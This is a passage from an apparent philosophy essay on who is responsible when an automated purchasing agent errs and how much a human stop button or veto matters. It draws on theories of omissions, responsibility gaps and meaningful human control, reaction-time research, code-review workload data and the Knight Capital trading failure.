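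One of Fischer and Ravizza's own examples, "Penned-In Sharks", is a problem for the second test. The sharks are in a pen, and a bad man will open the gate if anyone attempts a rescue. He never opens it, so Fischer and Ravizza set the opening aside and conclude that John is responsible for not saving the child. Clarke disagrees, comparing the case to one where the pen has a weak gate that an excited shark would have broken as soon as John entered the water. He sees no reason why a man at the gate should make John guiltier. The equivalent for Dana would be an engineer at the hosting company who will disable the button the moment anybody presses it. Nothing is wrong with the button at 10.03, but it gives her no more power over the mugs than a broken one would, so Clarke's verdict seems better.

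*The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* uses the three beach stories to argue against Frankfurt. If John isn't responsible when the sharks are loose, he isn't responsible when they are in the pen. If he isn't responsible then, he isn't responsible when the obstacle is a monitor who would have changed his mind. Anyone who still blames John in "Sloth" must reject one of these steps. On Clarke's condition, the second step fails because the monitor would have blocked John's intention, not his swim. One can fairly ask why an obstacle inside John's head should excuse him less than one in the water, since neither has any effect.

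The dispute remains unresolved. Nelkin and Rickless report that Clarke's book leaves it "uncertain" whether a person can be responsible for omitting what he could not have done. The earlier *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry* was more definite. *Moral Responsibility for Actions and Omissions* (2021) rejects the asymmetry with an argument that doesn't depend on any particular view of what omissions are. But the parties mostly disagree about cases where someone would have interfered with John's thoughts or with his attempt. They agree about the case where the sharks are already in the water, so they would presumably also agree about a button that an update has disconnected.

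McIntyre offers an explanation of why inability should matter more when someone omits to act. Acting exercises an ability, while omitting to act leaves one unexercised. Matthew's swimming connects him to the child's survival, whatever else might have brought it about. Nothing John did affected the child. His only connection with the death would be that he could have prevented it, and because of the sharks he could not have.

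### When stopping takes two

Inability can also come from another person's failure. Suppose that Dana and her colleague must both press "cancel" to stop a large order and, without consulting each other, neither bothers to. Each can truthfully say that pressing alone would have changed nothing. In a similar example from Sartorio, two workers must press two buttons at the same moment to prevent an explosion at a chemical plant, and both go on reading their magazines. She argues that both are responsible for the explosion, because otherwise each worker's wrongdoing would relieve the other of responsibility. She contrasts this with a case in which a machine was supposed to press the second button but jammed. There the worker is to blame for not trying but, by luck, isn't responsible for the explosion.

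Sartorio then argues that neither worker's failure caused the explosion. The first worker's failure didn't cause it when the machine jammed, just as a failure to swim out to someone doesn't cause their death when sharks would have prevented the rescue. What his failure caused can't depend on whether a person or a machine was in charge of the other button, so his failure didn't cause the explosion in the original case either. The cause was the failure of both buttons to go down together, and each worker shares responsibility for that. She compares this to a concertgoer who offends a friend by not clapping. The friend is offended by the missing clap, not by the stillness of either hand, since moving one hand would have been no better.

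Clarke's condition gives a different result. Dana's colleague wasn't going to press his button, so she couldn't have stopped the order even if she had intended to, and she isn't responsible for not stopping it. She might still share responsibility for the order because the two of them together failed to stop it, which is close to what Sartorio says. Without shared responsibility of this kind, two people who are both supposed to watch an agent could each excuse themselves by pointing to the other, and adding more safeguards like this one would leave fewer people answerable when the safeguards failed.

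### What Dana answers for

If Dana had a duty to check the order, a working stop button and no good excuse, she can be responsible under an omission account for her partner's loss as well as for her own inattention. This doesn't require that she bought anything. Because the account requires only a duty and the power to prevent the outcome, it also applies to the concert tickets, which her instructions never covered.

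Failing to cancel can't make her the author of the order. Clarke remarks that an omission is no more a special case of action than the absence of a lion is a special kind of animal. Deciding not to press a working button is not an act of ordering, even if she had a duty to press it. If the order was hers because of what she had told the agent to do, it was hers before the notice arrived. Her partner can ask why she didn't cancel, and she owes him an answer. But if he asks why she wanted 600 mugs from a supplier they had never used, she can truthfully say that she didn't want them.

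## Theories that base responsibility on control

Under an omission account, Dana is excused if her cancel button did not work, because she could not have prevented the purchase. Philosophers of technology have worried about such cases for two decades. Most accept that people are responsible only for what they control, so they ask who remains responsible when people hand control to machines. They define control in different ways, and how much a stop button matters depends on the definition.

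### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He holds a person responsible for an act if she knows the relevant facts, can freely form a decision and can choose among alternatives. The user of an ordinary machine usually meets this standard, because she can learn from the manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns a candle in the normal way and sets fire to her house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

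Matthias argues that machines that keep learning in use don't fit this division. In one of his examples, adaptive software runs the lifts in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lifts had changed their own settings since he sold them, so he could not have predicted or prevented the delay. Such software learns by trial and error, so it will make mistakes even if its designers made none. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them. Society must either accept these gaps in responsibility or stop using the machines, and he doesn't think it will stop.

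Dana could not have predicted an order for 600 mugs, but unlike the lift manufacturer she could have prevented it, so the stop button takes away one of the two excuses. Matthias also says that an operator with reduced control bears less responsibility or none. His example is a technician on Earth who loses a vehicle on Mars in a sandstorm while controlling it by radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* restates his view in terms of how far people can "directly control or intervene in" what a machine does. By that reasoning Dana bears more responsibility with the button than without it, though Matthias offers no way to tell how much more.

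In a footnote, he considers having a human expert check every diagnosis made by a program that looks for lung cancer in images of cells. He calls this the trivial solution, because the program is meant for places that have no expert, and if every machine came with one, nobody would need the machine. This argument is convincing where checking an answer takes nearly as much skill as producing it. It is less convincing for Dana, who might need an afternoon to compare suppliers but could see in seconds that 600 mugs are too many.

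In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity. As Schieman summarises the argument, we could not justly hold the engineers, the commanders who sent the weapon into combat, or the machine itself responsible. Sparrow infers that no such weapon can satisfy the rules of just conduct in war, since these require that someone be responsible for unjustified killing. A soldier who could have called the weapon off is another candidate, but that ability doesn't show that he deserves the blame, because he may have had no reason to think anything was wrong.

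### Whether a veto makes the mechanism one's own

Writers on machines have most often borrowed Fischer and Ravizza's theory of control, which requires control to be reasons-responsive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out its two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

One condition for responsibility is that the process leading to the act is "moderately" responsive to reasons. In a wide enough range of circumstances, it would have to lead the person to recognise strong reasons against the act and hold back. An agoraphobic may see that she ought to go out and help someone in the street and still find it almost impossible, so her phobia excuses her. The other condition is that the process is the person's own. She makes it her own by taking responsibility for it, which requires her to see, on the basis of appropriate evidence, that her decisions affect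 the world and that others may judge her for those effects. Brainwashed people fail this condition.

The responsiveness condition depends on how the process would behave in other circumstances, whether or not the person could bring those circumstances about. So the theory seems to disregard both Dana's unused button and the instructor's unused brake in the dual-control car.

The veto would matter, though, if it could make the software's way of choosing suppliers Dana's own. An example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggests that ownership doesn't depend on a veto. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that she is relying on chance, and she cannot blame the coin for the result, even if she has promised to abide by the toss and has no way to undo it. A person can also have a veto without ownership, as Dana's colleague does. He has the same button on his phone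 but never took responsibility for how the agent chooses.

Dana's notices do more than her button to make the mechanism her own. Each notice she reads shows her what the agent does on her account, and after a few months she could hardly claim not to know that it sometimes overbuys. A list of completed orders with no button would have the same effect.

The button more plausibly affects responsiveness. The software alone responds to prices, stock levels and the budget, but not to the fact that Dana's partner would bear a loss. The software and an attentive Dana together do respond to it, because she would cancel. If she never looks at her phone, the combination responds no better than the software does. Fischer and Ravizza focus on the process that actually operates, and when the phone is in Dana's coat, that process may well be the software alone. Their theory gives no clear rule for deciding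 whether an unused button is part of the mechanism.

The theory is easier to apply to Dana's own decisions. A coin doesn't respond to reasons, so if the person who tosses it is responsible for the result, it must be because her decision to toss it responded to reasons. Dana's decision to use the agent could make her responsible in the same way, whether or not she has a stop button.

### Tracking and tracing

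"Meaningful human control" began as a demand in the debate about autonomous weapons, and for several years nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven supply one by treating the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, then adapting Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions.

Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. They take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave the right answers, but only because it was tracking the snow in which most of the wolves stood, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

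The tracing condition is that at least one person among those who design or use the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, two things. She must grasp what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may legitimately judge her for those effects. A single person has to meet both requirements. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody meets the condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that there is arguably a responsibility gap. (Their name for the condition comes from cases like the drunk driver's, in which we trace responsibility for a crash to an earlier decision to drink. But the condition itself calls for a person with the right understanding, whether or not anything has gone wrong.)

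They present both conditions as necessary for meaningful control, and neither mentions stopping. Suppose Dana removes the cancel button. She limits the agent to five suppliers she knows, caps every order at two months' sales, marks the seasonal goods, and tests the agent on last year's figures until she knows how it behaves. She also tells her partner that she will answer for what it buys. If mug sales fall, the agent orders fewer, as she would want. Both conditions hold, although nobody can stop an order once the agent has placed it.

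Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence. They argue that control doesn't require closeness to the effect in space or time, in reply to some critics of autonomous weapons who say a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They add that people can improve tracking by changing the surroundings. For example, a self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if it has a lane to itself.

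A shop can also have a live veto without meaningful human control. Suppose the agent buys the products whose photographs attract the most clicks. Its developers know this but assume that shopkeepers check the orders. Dana believes it follows sales. Her nephew is minding the phone, and he knows only to press "cancel" if the screen turns red. The shop has a live veto, but the agent tracks clicks rather than sales, and nobody meets the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a description that fits the nephew's role, "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

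A veto can still help meet the tracking condition, because that condition applies to the whole arrangement, including the people and the screens they use. If Dana reads her notices and knows her shop, the arrangement responds to reasons the software cannot take into account.

She can also check beforehand that her veto works. Modern aircraft have systems that swerve to avoid a collision, and pilots may override them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that an operator in this position must make sure in advance that the system will let her do what she ought to do. If she could have checked and didn't, she may be responsible for what happens when the system prevents her from doing it. On this view, the update that disconnected Dana's button doesn't automatically excuse her. It matters whether she should have tested the button now and then, and whether the software company made that unreasonably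 difficult.

Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that tracking demands too much. He imagines setting his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit on a day when he is expecting a colleague whose medical condition requires a warmer room. The thermostat cannot respond to that need, but Wood says that he still controls it and has merely forgotten about his colleague. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that the relevant reasons vary with the context, and that a thermostat normally has to follow only its setting. Wood seems right that he controls the device, but their condition concerns control over its effects, and he has less of that on the day of the visit than he thinks.

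Wood argues that people control a machine mainly through the limits they set before it starts. An anti-tank weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer, for example, may be acceptable if it is used only at night and far from building sites. He calls a system "will-extending" if a competent user can rely on it to carry out her purpose, and "will-offloading" if people surrender their judgement to it. On his view, a soldier who approves every target a program recommends controls nothing, even though he makes the final decision on each strike. The same would be true of Dana if she judged each order solely by the software's figures.

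Wood attributes authorship of all the outcomes to the users of will-extending systems. That is too strong for outcomes they could not have anticipated, and it is hard to reconcile with his own requirement that a user be able to foresee reasonably well what the system will do. He also excludes systems that keep learning while in use, which are the ones that troubled Matthias. If Dana's agent adjusts itself to the orders she leaves uncancelled, the limits she set in the spring are a poorer guide each month to what it will buy, and a live veto becomes more important.

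### Supervisors and commanders

Sven Nyholm suggests regarding a person and an autonomous machine as collaborators, with the person as supervisor. He argues that people can be responsible for what learning machines do in roughly the way a principal is responsible for an agent (reported in Constantinescu 2025, *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*). On this view, we can say that the software, not Dana, picked the supplier and that she must still answer for the choice.

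A supervisor can usually stop the work, give instructions, review results and end the arrangement. Someone with none of these powers would hardly count as a supervisor, but a supervisor doesn't need all of them all the time. A bakery owner supervises her night baker even though she is asleep while he bakes. Dana's bank can block any payment, but it doesn't supervise her agent.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, rejects Sparrow's conclusion and argues that we can use the chain of command to determine who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. If a commander's responsibility comes from her position and her orders, she can be responsible for a weapon she cannot call back.

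A general's ability to stop an autonomous weapon affects whether she may responsibly launch it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon of what a general must consider before using such weapons, including whether she or her staff could deactivate the weapon immediately if conditions required it. Similarly, Dana can give her agent fairly loose instructions as long as she reads the notices and can cancel. If she gives up the ability to cancel, she owes it to her partner to give the agent stricter instructions.

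### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. A gap would require that a machine did something for which blame is fitting, but that there is no human whom anyone can blame. They argue that these two conditions contradict each other. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and people can only have a reason to do what is possible. So if blame is fitting, there must be someone whom it is possible to blame. The claim that people can only have a reason to do what is possible is open to question, since a man may seem to have a reason to apologise to a friend who has died.

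Their explanation of why people believe in gaps doesn't depend on that step. People sometimes mistake an accident for a wrong, or overlook a good excuse or indirect blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators, who take part directly in what a system does, from enablers, who design, maintain or regulate it. If a factory's safety officers fail to install a guard and a machine injures a worker, the operators may have an excuse, but the safety officers are to blame.

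Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also object to using human wrongdoers as the standard. Johannes Himmelreich, who wrote about responsibility for killer robots in 2019, counts something as a responsibility gap only if a human who did the same thing would be responsible for it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, whom nobody blames. The comparison doesn't fully settle the matter, because people often ask where the parents were when a small child causes damage. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can accept that question, because it is about enablers.

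They think the real problem is the control gap. A machine has a control gap if it has less control over what it does than the moral control it should have or imitate. In practice, this means that it exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has one too, but a careful driver who crashes because the sun dazzles her does not. A gap can exist for months without causing harm, and whoever enables the machine has a duty to close it.

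Dana's agent could order any quantity the budget allowed, so on this view the shop may have had a control gap since the spring, even while every order was sensible. Her stop button narrows the gap if she uses it well. A limit on quantities would also narrow it, and wouldn't depend on her attention. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention several ways to close such gaps, including technical barriers, restrictions on where a machine may work, and better means for people to intervene, which would include a stop button.

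The button also seems to make Dana an operator as well as an enabler, so she may be directly to blame for a bad order, though she may have an excuse. Without the button, she would only be an enabler, and her blame would be indirect.

Daniel Tigard agrees that there is no responsibility gap. According to Constantinescu, he thinks the apparent gap disappears once we are clear about the concepts. If he is right, we don't need a stop button to have somebody who answers for the machine. The button may still prevent harm, and it gives Dana's partner one more thing to ask her about.

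### Avatars and the four conditions

In *The Control Paradox* (2020), Di Nucci argues that people often have to give up control in order to gain it. Pilots let the autopilot land in poor visibility because it does so better than they do. When delegation succeeds, a person remains in control without having to do the controlling. A stop button can reassure her that she is still in control, but the delegation has failed if she has to use it every day.

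Constantinescu applies the paradox to AI avatars, which are digital or robotic stand-ins for particular people. Developers train each avatar on its user's data, and the user operates it only part of the time. In one laboratory project, an avatar handles the routine part of customer conversations so that one operator can serve three or more customers. In a robotics competition, an operator moved a robot's arm towards a screw while the robot lined up its own hand. An avatar might also translate its user's speech as she talks, or dodge a bullet before she could react.

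In each case the person gains control over the outcome by handing the process over to the software. Constantinescu calls this the proxy-control paradox. It produces what she calls a control gap, in which nobody really controls what the avatar does. (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use the same term for too little control relative to the risk.) She adds a knowledge gap that Paula Sweeney described earlier, in which nobody can be sure that the avatar will decide as the person would have in a new situation. Together the two gaps make up a "proxy gap", in which there may be nobody we can rightly hold responsible.

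Pilots also delegate a process when they use an autopilot. Constantinescu says they are not to blame if it causes a crash, unless they should have known better than to use it. But an avatar has its user's face and voice, so she expects people to blame the user without investigating. Users may even blame themselves. In an experiment by Laura Aymerich-Franch and colleagues, participants felt as if a humanoid robot's body were their own. When the robot insulted someone in the participant's voice, participants felt guilty and wanted to apologise. Their guilt is not evidence that they were responsible, because they did nothing to produce the insult.

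Constantinescu nevertheless thinks that a user can rightly be responsible for what her avatar does if she meets four conditions.

- Understanding. The user knows and accepts that the software will shape, and often take over, what the avatar says and does.
- Personalization. The software has learned from the user's own data, including her values and goals, and any further data fit them. She must also have been able to choose a different system, so an employee whose company imposes an avatar on her may fail this condition.
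- Veto. The user can prevent an action of the avatar while she is using it.
- Outcome. The avatar actually gives the user more control over results than she would have had without it. She fails this condition if the software malfunctions or if the company that supplied it concealed the risks.

Constantinescu presents these as a minimum. If a user does not meet them, the blame may fall on the organisation that supplied or deployed the avatar, or on nobody.

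Constantinescu says that a user without a veto has only "diminished agency", which is not a good enough ground for holding the user responsible. She then says that diminished agency would lead to diminished responsibility. These are different claims, since a person with diminished responsibility still has some. Her condition also involves more than a stop button. She says that the user doesn't have to control every small step, but must be able to decide, at the start and at certain points along the way, how much to leave to the avatar. She also asks for continuous feedback between the software and the user.

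Dana's agent is not an avatar, but the conditions fit it fairly well. She knows that software chooses her suppliers, it works from her brief and her sales, and she has a veto. The outcome condition is harder to apply. If the order for 600 mugs was a malfunction, Dana fails that condition and isn't responsible. That is plausible if she never saw the notice, but not if she recognised the mistake and deliberately let the order through. The software would be just as faulty in that case, but Dana would plainly be responsible because she could have vetoed the order. The outcome condition therefore seems too strict for a user who knowingly lets an error stand.

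Constantinescu also considers an avatar that works as its designers intended and still causes trouble. At a summit in 1987, President Reagan said that he and Mikhail Gorbachev were meeting as "adversaries". The interpreter chose the Russian word for "competitors" because he knew the obvious translation would sound insulting. Software that translated correctly but without the interpreter's tact might have caused offence, and Reagan could have vetoed its choice only if he had known enough Russian to notice the problem.

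### Giving up the veto on purpose

Suppose Dana tires of the notices in June and switches off the ten-minute delay, and the 600 mugs arrive in July. On a strict reading of the veto condition, she is less responsible than she would have been in May, or not responsible at all. Her partner would object that switching off the delay was itself careless.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks discuss a more extreme version, in which people set up a machine to do something wrong so that they can escape blame. They argue that these people are indirectly to blame because they arranged it. The same applies to Dana if she switched off the delay so that nobody could ask her why she hadn't cancelled.

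Most people who give up a veto are not trying to avoid blame. Dana may have found the notices annoying and not thought about what might happen. As with the drunk driver, we can trace her responsibility for the mugs back to her choice to give up the veto, to the extent that she could have foreseen such an order in June. She could not have foreseen this supplier or this number, but she could have foreseen that the agent would eventually buy far too much, and that is enough to make her answerable for the loss.

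She might also have had a good reason to remove the button. Perhaps she noticed that she kept cancelling sensible orders in a hurry, so she replaced it with a cap on quantities and a list of approved suppliers. If a bad order still got through, it might be nobody's fault, like the accident of the driver dazzled by the sun. She would be excused because she had taken reasonable care, not because the button was missing.

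People are less responsible for an agent's actions if someone else took away their veto. If the software company had removed the delay without telling Dana, her partner should complain to the company. A machine can also become too fast for anyone to stop, and then its users' responsibility depends largely on whether they foresaw this.

Constantinescu could reply that the Dana who switched off the delay did meet the condition, because Dana could decide how much to delegate and chose to delegate everything. Constantinescu's text allows this reading, but the condition then requires only a real choice about how much power to keep, not the ability to stop the agent. This version is easier to defend as a condition of responsibility, but it gives less support to the idea that losing the veto diminishes responsibility.

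A person can go further and accept responsibility for everything a machine will do. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone of high enough standing could give such a "blank check" for military robots. If Dana told her partner in June that she would answer for whatever the agent bought, he can hold her to it whether or not she could have cancelled the purchase. But a promise seems better suited to settling who must cover a loss than who deserves blame for it. Her partner could demand the money without thinking she had done anything wrong.

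### What a stop button adds, theory by theory

| Theory | What it asks for | What a stop button adds |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Someone with enough control over the machine's act | A power to avert the act, and so some responsibility, of uncertain amount |
| Reasons-responsive control | A mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own | Nothing to ownership; better responsiveness if she actually pays attention |
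| Meaningful human control | Tracking and tracing | Help with tracking if an informed person uses it, and a duty to check that it works |
| Will-extending systems | A competent user who sets suitable limits in advance | Nothing essential; more if the system learns in use |
| Supervised collaboration | A person with authority over the machine's work | One of a supervisor's several powers |
| Chain of command | A person whose role makes her answerable | More freedom in deciding what she may responsibly launch |
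| Control paradox | Delegation that leaves the person in control | A safeguard, which she should seldom need |
| Control gaps | Enough control to keep the risk to others acceptable | One way among several to reduce the risk |
| Denial of any gap (Tigard) | Clear concepts of responsibility | Nothing, because there is no gap to close |
| Four conditions for avatars | Understanding, personalization, veto and outcome control together | A necessary condition, but not enough without the other three |
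| "Blank check" | A person of standing who accepts responsibility | Nothing |

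## When the machine acts faster than a person can stop it

Every theory that gives weight to a stop button assumes that the person can use it in time. Dana had a generous ten minutes to cancel one order for mugs. Other automated systems act within milliseconds, or allow plenty of time to stop each act but perform far more acts than anyone can check. In both cases the button may work and still give the person hardly any control.

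### The steps in a stop

The intervention window is the time between the moment a person could notice a faulty act and the moment after which nobody can prevent its effect. For the mug order, it ran from 10.02 to 10.12. Within those ten minutes Dana had to notice the message, understand that 600 mugs was a mistake, decide to cancel and press the button, and the software then had to halt the order. She could stop the order only if

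notice + understand + decide + signal + halt ≤ intervention window.

Suppose she looks at her phone at 10.09, spends a minute checking the storeroom and then presses "cancel". She is in time. But if the supplier's computer took three minutes to process a cancellation, she would be too late, even though the countdown on her phone still showed almost two minutes left.

A person can shorten the total time by taking some of the steps in advance. If Dana has already decided to cancel any order for more than 200 items, she only has to read the number of items and doesn't need to think about the storeroom.

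### How late a person can stop her own movement

Neuroscientists have studied the lower limit of these times in movements that people start themselves. In the 1980s Benjamin Libet measured the readiness potential, a slow electrical change in the brain that precedes such movements. It began about 350 milliseconds before people reported an intention to move, according to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*. Libet proposed that the brain begins the process unconsciously and that the conscious mind can still veto it. He did not take his results as evidence against free will, though many readers did.

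On Libet's account, people can veto their impulses but don't start them, which is roughly Dana's position with her agent. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* describes how the veto was meant to save at least part of moral responsibility. Someone who feels an urge to hit another person can hold back, and is responsible if he doesn't. But sometimes the right thing to do is a positive action, and the power to suppress urges can't produce one. Dana's button has the same limitation, since she has nothing to cancel if the agent forgets to order fire extinguishers. The paper also mentions recent experiments that seem to show no readiness potential before more deliberate choices, so Libet's results may not apply to decisions that matter.

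His proposal only works if there is time for a veto after the readiness potential begins. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) tested this with a game in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*. Schultze-Kraft (2016) describes the game in full in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*. Participants sat in front of a screen with one foot near a pedal. When a circle turned green, they waited two seconds and could then press the pedal whenever they liked, unless the circle turned red. They earned a bonus for presses made before the circle turned red.

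In the first stage, the red light came on at random. The researchers used these trials to train a program to recognise each person's readiness potential, and in the second stage the program turned the light red whenever it predicted a movement. Before the third stage, they told participants that the computer was predicting their movements and asked them to be unpredictable. Twelve people took part. The researchers excluded two whose brain signals were too weak for the program, and the other ten completed about 326 trials each.

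Participants beat the computer in 66.5 per cent of trials when the red lights were random, and in 31.9 per cent against the program. Knowing about the program didn't help, since they won 30.8 per cent of trials in the third stage. A sensor on the calf muscle recorded when each movement began. If the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before that moment, participants hardly ever moved. If it turned red later, they started to move, though they could sometimes pull back before the pedal went down. The readiness potential starts more than a second before the movement, so for most of that second people could still change their minds.

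In about a third of the trials, the light turned red and the participant did not move. Either she had cancelled a movement or the program had raised a false alarm. Schultze-Kraft looked for a separate brain signal of preparation in these trials and detected it with 58.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is weak evidence about any single trial, but it suggests that some were real cancellations.

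Schultze-Kraft explains the 200 milliseconds as the time a person needs to react to a stop signal. Estimates vary with the method, and *Probing for Intentions* cites a study by Matsuhashi and Hallett that put the point of no return at about 130 milliseconds before the movement. The point also shifts from one movement to the next. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review of work with the equipment used in the pedal game, says it may be impossible to tell when a person has passed the point in a particular case.

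Psychologists usually study stopping with a task in which people respond quickly to an arrow but, on some trials, see a signal telling them not to. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard model as a race between a process that produces the response and a process that stops it. A successful stop leaves no response to time, so researchers estimate how long stopping takes from how often people fail to stop at different delays between the arrow and the signal. Verbruggen and colleagues recommend showing the signal on only a quarter of trials, because people who expect it begin to hold back their responses. They also report that people sometimes respond even when the signal appears together with the arrow, which suggests that the stopping process does not always start.

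These experiments leave out most of what Dana has to do. The participants in the pedal game were watching the light, knew what red meant and had agreed beforehand to obey it. Their reaction time of about a fifth of a second therefore covers only the steps that remain after understanding and deciding, under favourable conditions. Someone who supervises a machine must usually also work out what has gone wrong. A driver taking over from an automated system has to look up, grasp the situation and choose between braking and steering. At 108 kilometres an hour, the car travels 30 metres for every second this takes.

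The review *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* advises against using a predicted intention to trigger any critical action. A device that did this could move before its user does, but she would lose the chance to reconsider. If a veto is her only control, the device might act before she can use it.

### Enough time for each order, too little for all of them

A long window does not guarantee control either. Suppose Dana's shop has grown into a large online business, and the agent now places 400 orders an hour, each still with a ten-minute window. Dana needs 40 seconds to check an order properly, so even if she does nothing else all day, she can check only 90 orders an hour.

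She can check 90 orders an hour, which is 22.5 per cent of those the agent places, and she recognises only 60 per cent of the bad orders she checks. If she picks orders at random, she stops 13.5 per cent of the bad ones. If the agent placed only 90 orders an hour, she could check them all and would stop 60 per cent.

Suppose also that one order in fifty is bad. She does the same amount of checking at either speed, so she catches about one bad order an hour. The number that get past her rises from fewer than one an hour at 90 orders an hour to about seven at 400.

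The ten-minute window is fifteen times as long as a check, so each order on its own passes the test for a stop. But 67 orders arrive in those ten minutes, and she has time to check only fifteen. Doubling the window would not help, because the orders would only wait longer before going through unread. She would need four or five people, fewer orders, or a quicker way to check. If she halved her checking time, she could check twice as many orders, and would stop more bad ones as long as she still recognised over 30 per cent of the bad orders she saw. She might also do much better by checking the largest orders first.

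Her partner can truthfully say that she could have cancelled the mug order. He could say the same about any order that hour, but she could not have cancelled every bad one, because she had no way of knowing which they were. It is unfair to judge her as though she had only one order to look at, but he can reasonably ask how she chose which orders to look at and why she was trying to oversee 400 an hour alone.

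Something similar has happened to people who review computer code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

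The company roughly reached its target. The 564 developers with at least three active months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment but still commented on about three a month, much as Dana still checks 90 orders an hour.

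Code review is closer to an approval rule than to a veto rule, so speed affects it differently. Under a strict approval rule, unchecked work piles up. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to completion, after allowing for their author, month and size. But a growing queue puts pressure on people to approve work quickly or let software approve it, and late in the period the company began sending some changes through automatic approval.

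Code did not obviously get worse with less human review. Developers reversed no larger a share of their changes than before, and were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects and that the company may have applied its AI label to safer changes. Reviewers who approved a change without comment may also have read it carefully and had nothing to add. The study covers only one company, which had generous AI budgets and let developers choose when to adopt the tools. It is good evidence that human attention did not keep pace with output there, but much weaker evidence about the consequences.

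The pattern elsewhere is less uniform. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People continued to review about 80 per cent of changes without signs of AI use. The rate was somewhat lower for changes with such signs, but the gap vanished after accounting for who contributed them. The rate fell clearly only for the most heavily automated accounts, to below 30 per cent, and it was already only about 50 per cent for these accounts in early 2024, before AI agents spread.

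### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In August 2012 a fault at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, showed what can happen when nobody can check each act. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. What follows draws on the detailed account by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates that market, in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

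Knight was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges, and a technician missed one of them. That server still held code that Knight had long since stopped using. The old code had counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when an order was complete, but engineers had since moved the counter. On the morning of 1 August, 212 small customer orders triggered the old code, which kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks, and it eventually lost more than $460 million.

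Knight's system made about 1,500 trades a second for 45 minutes. Nobody can veto a trade in less than a thousandth of a second, so Knight's staff had no control over the individual trades. They could still have disconnected the system, and 45 minutes was a long time to do it in. The delay came from the steps before the shutdown.

Staff could have noticed the fault before trading began. An internal system sent 97 e-mails that referred to the error, starting at 8.01, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and people generally didn't read them. Soon after the market opened at 9.30, senior staff saw an unusually large holding build up in one account. They could not quickly understand it, because that account collected shares from several sources. The monitoring screen did not display the firm's limits, gave no automatic warnings and lagged when trading was heavy.

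The staff also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to repair it while it was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made matters worse, because the old code then started up on those servers too.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC 2013). The SEC charged the firm with connecting the system to the market without adequate controls, not with an employee's failure to stop a particular trade. A regulator's settlement does not decide who was morally to blame, but the charge fits the facts. The firm could have controlled whether the system ran and under what limits, but nobody could have controlled the trades one by one.

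### Stopping an order and stopping the agent

A person may be unable to veto each output of a fast agent but still able to stop the whole system. Knight's staff could no longer veto any single trade. At 400 orders an hour, Dana can no longer veto most orders individually, but she can still halt the agent with one touch, and this changes what we can attribute to her.

If Dana can only halt the agent, then even on the capacity view her action is at most running the agent, not buying 600 mugs. Someone who can cut off a town's electricity does not switch on each of its lamps. Dana did let the agent run between ten and eleven, and she can be asked to justify that. If she had explicitly asked for an order, it would still be hers no matter how fast the agent placed it.

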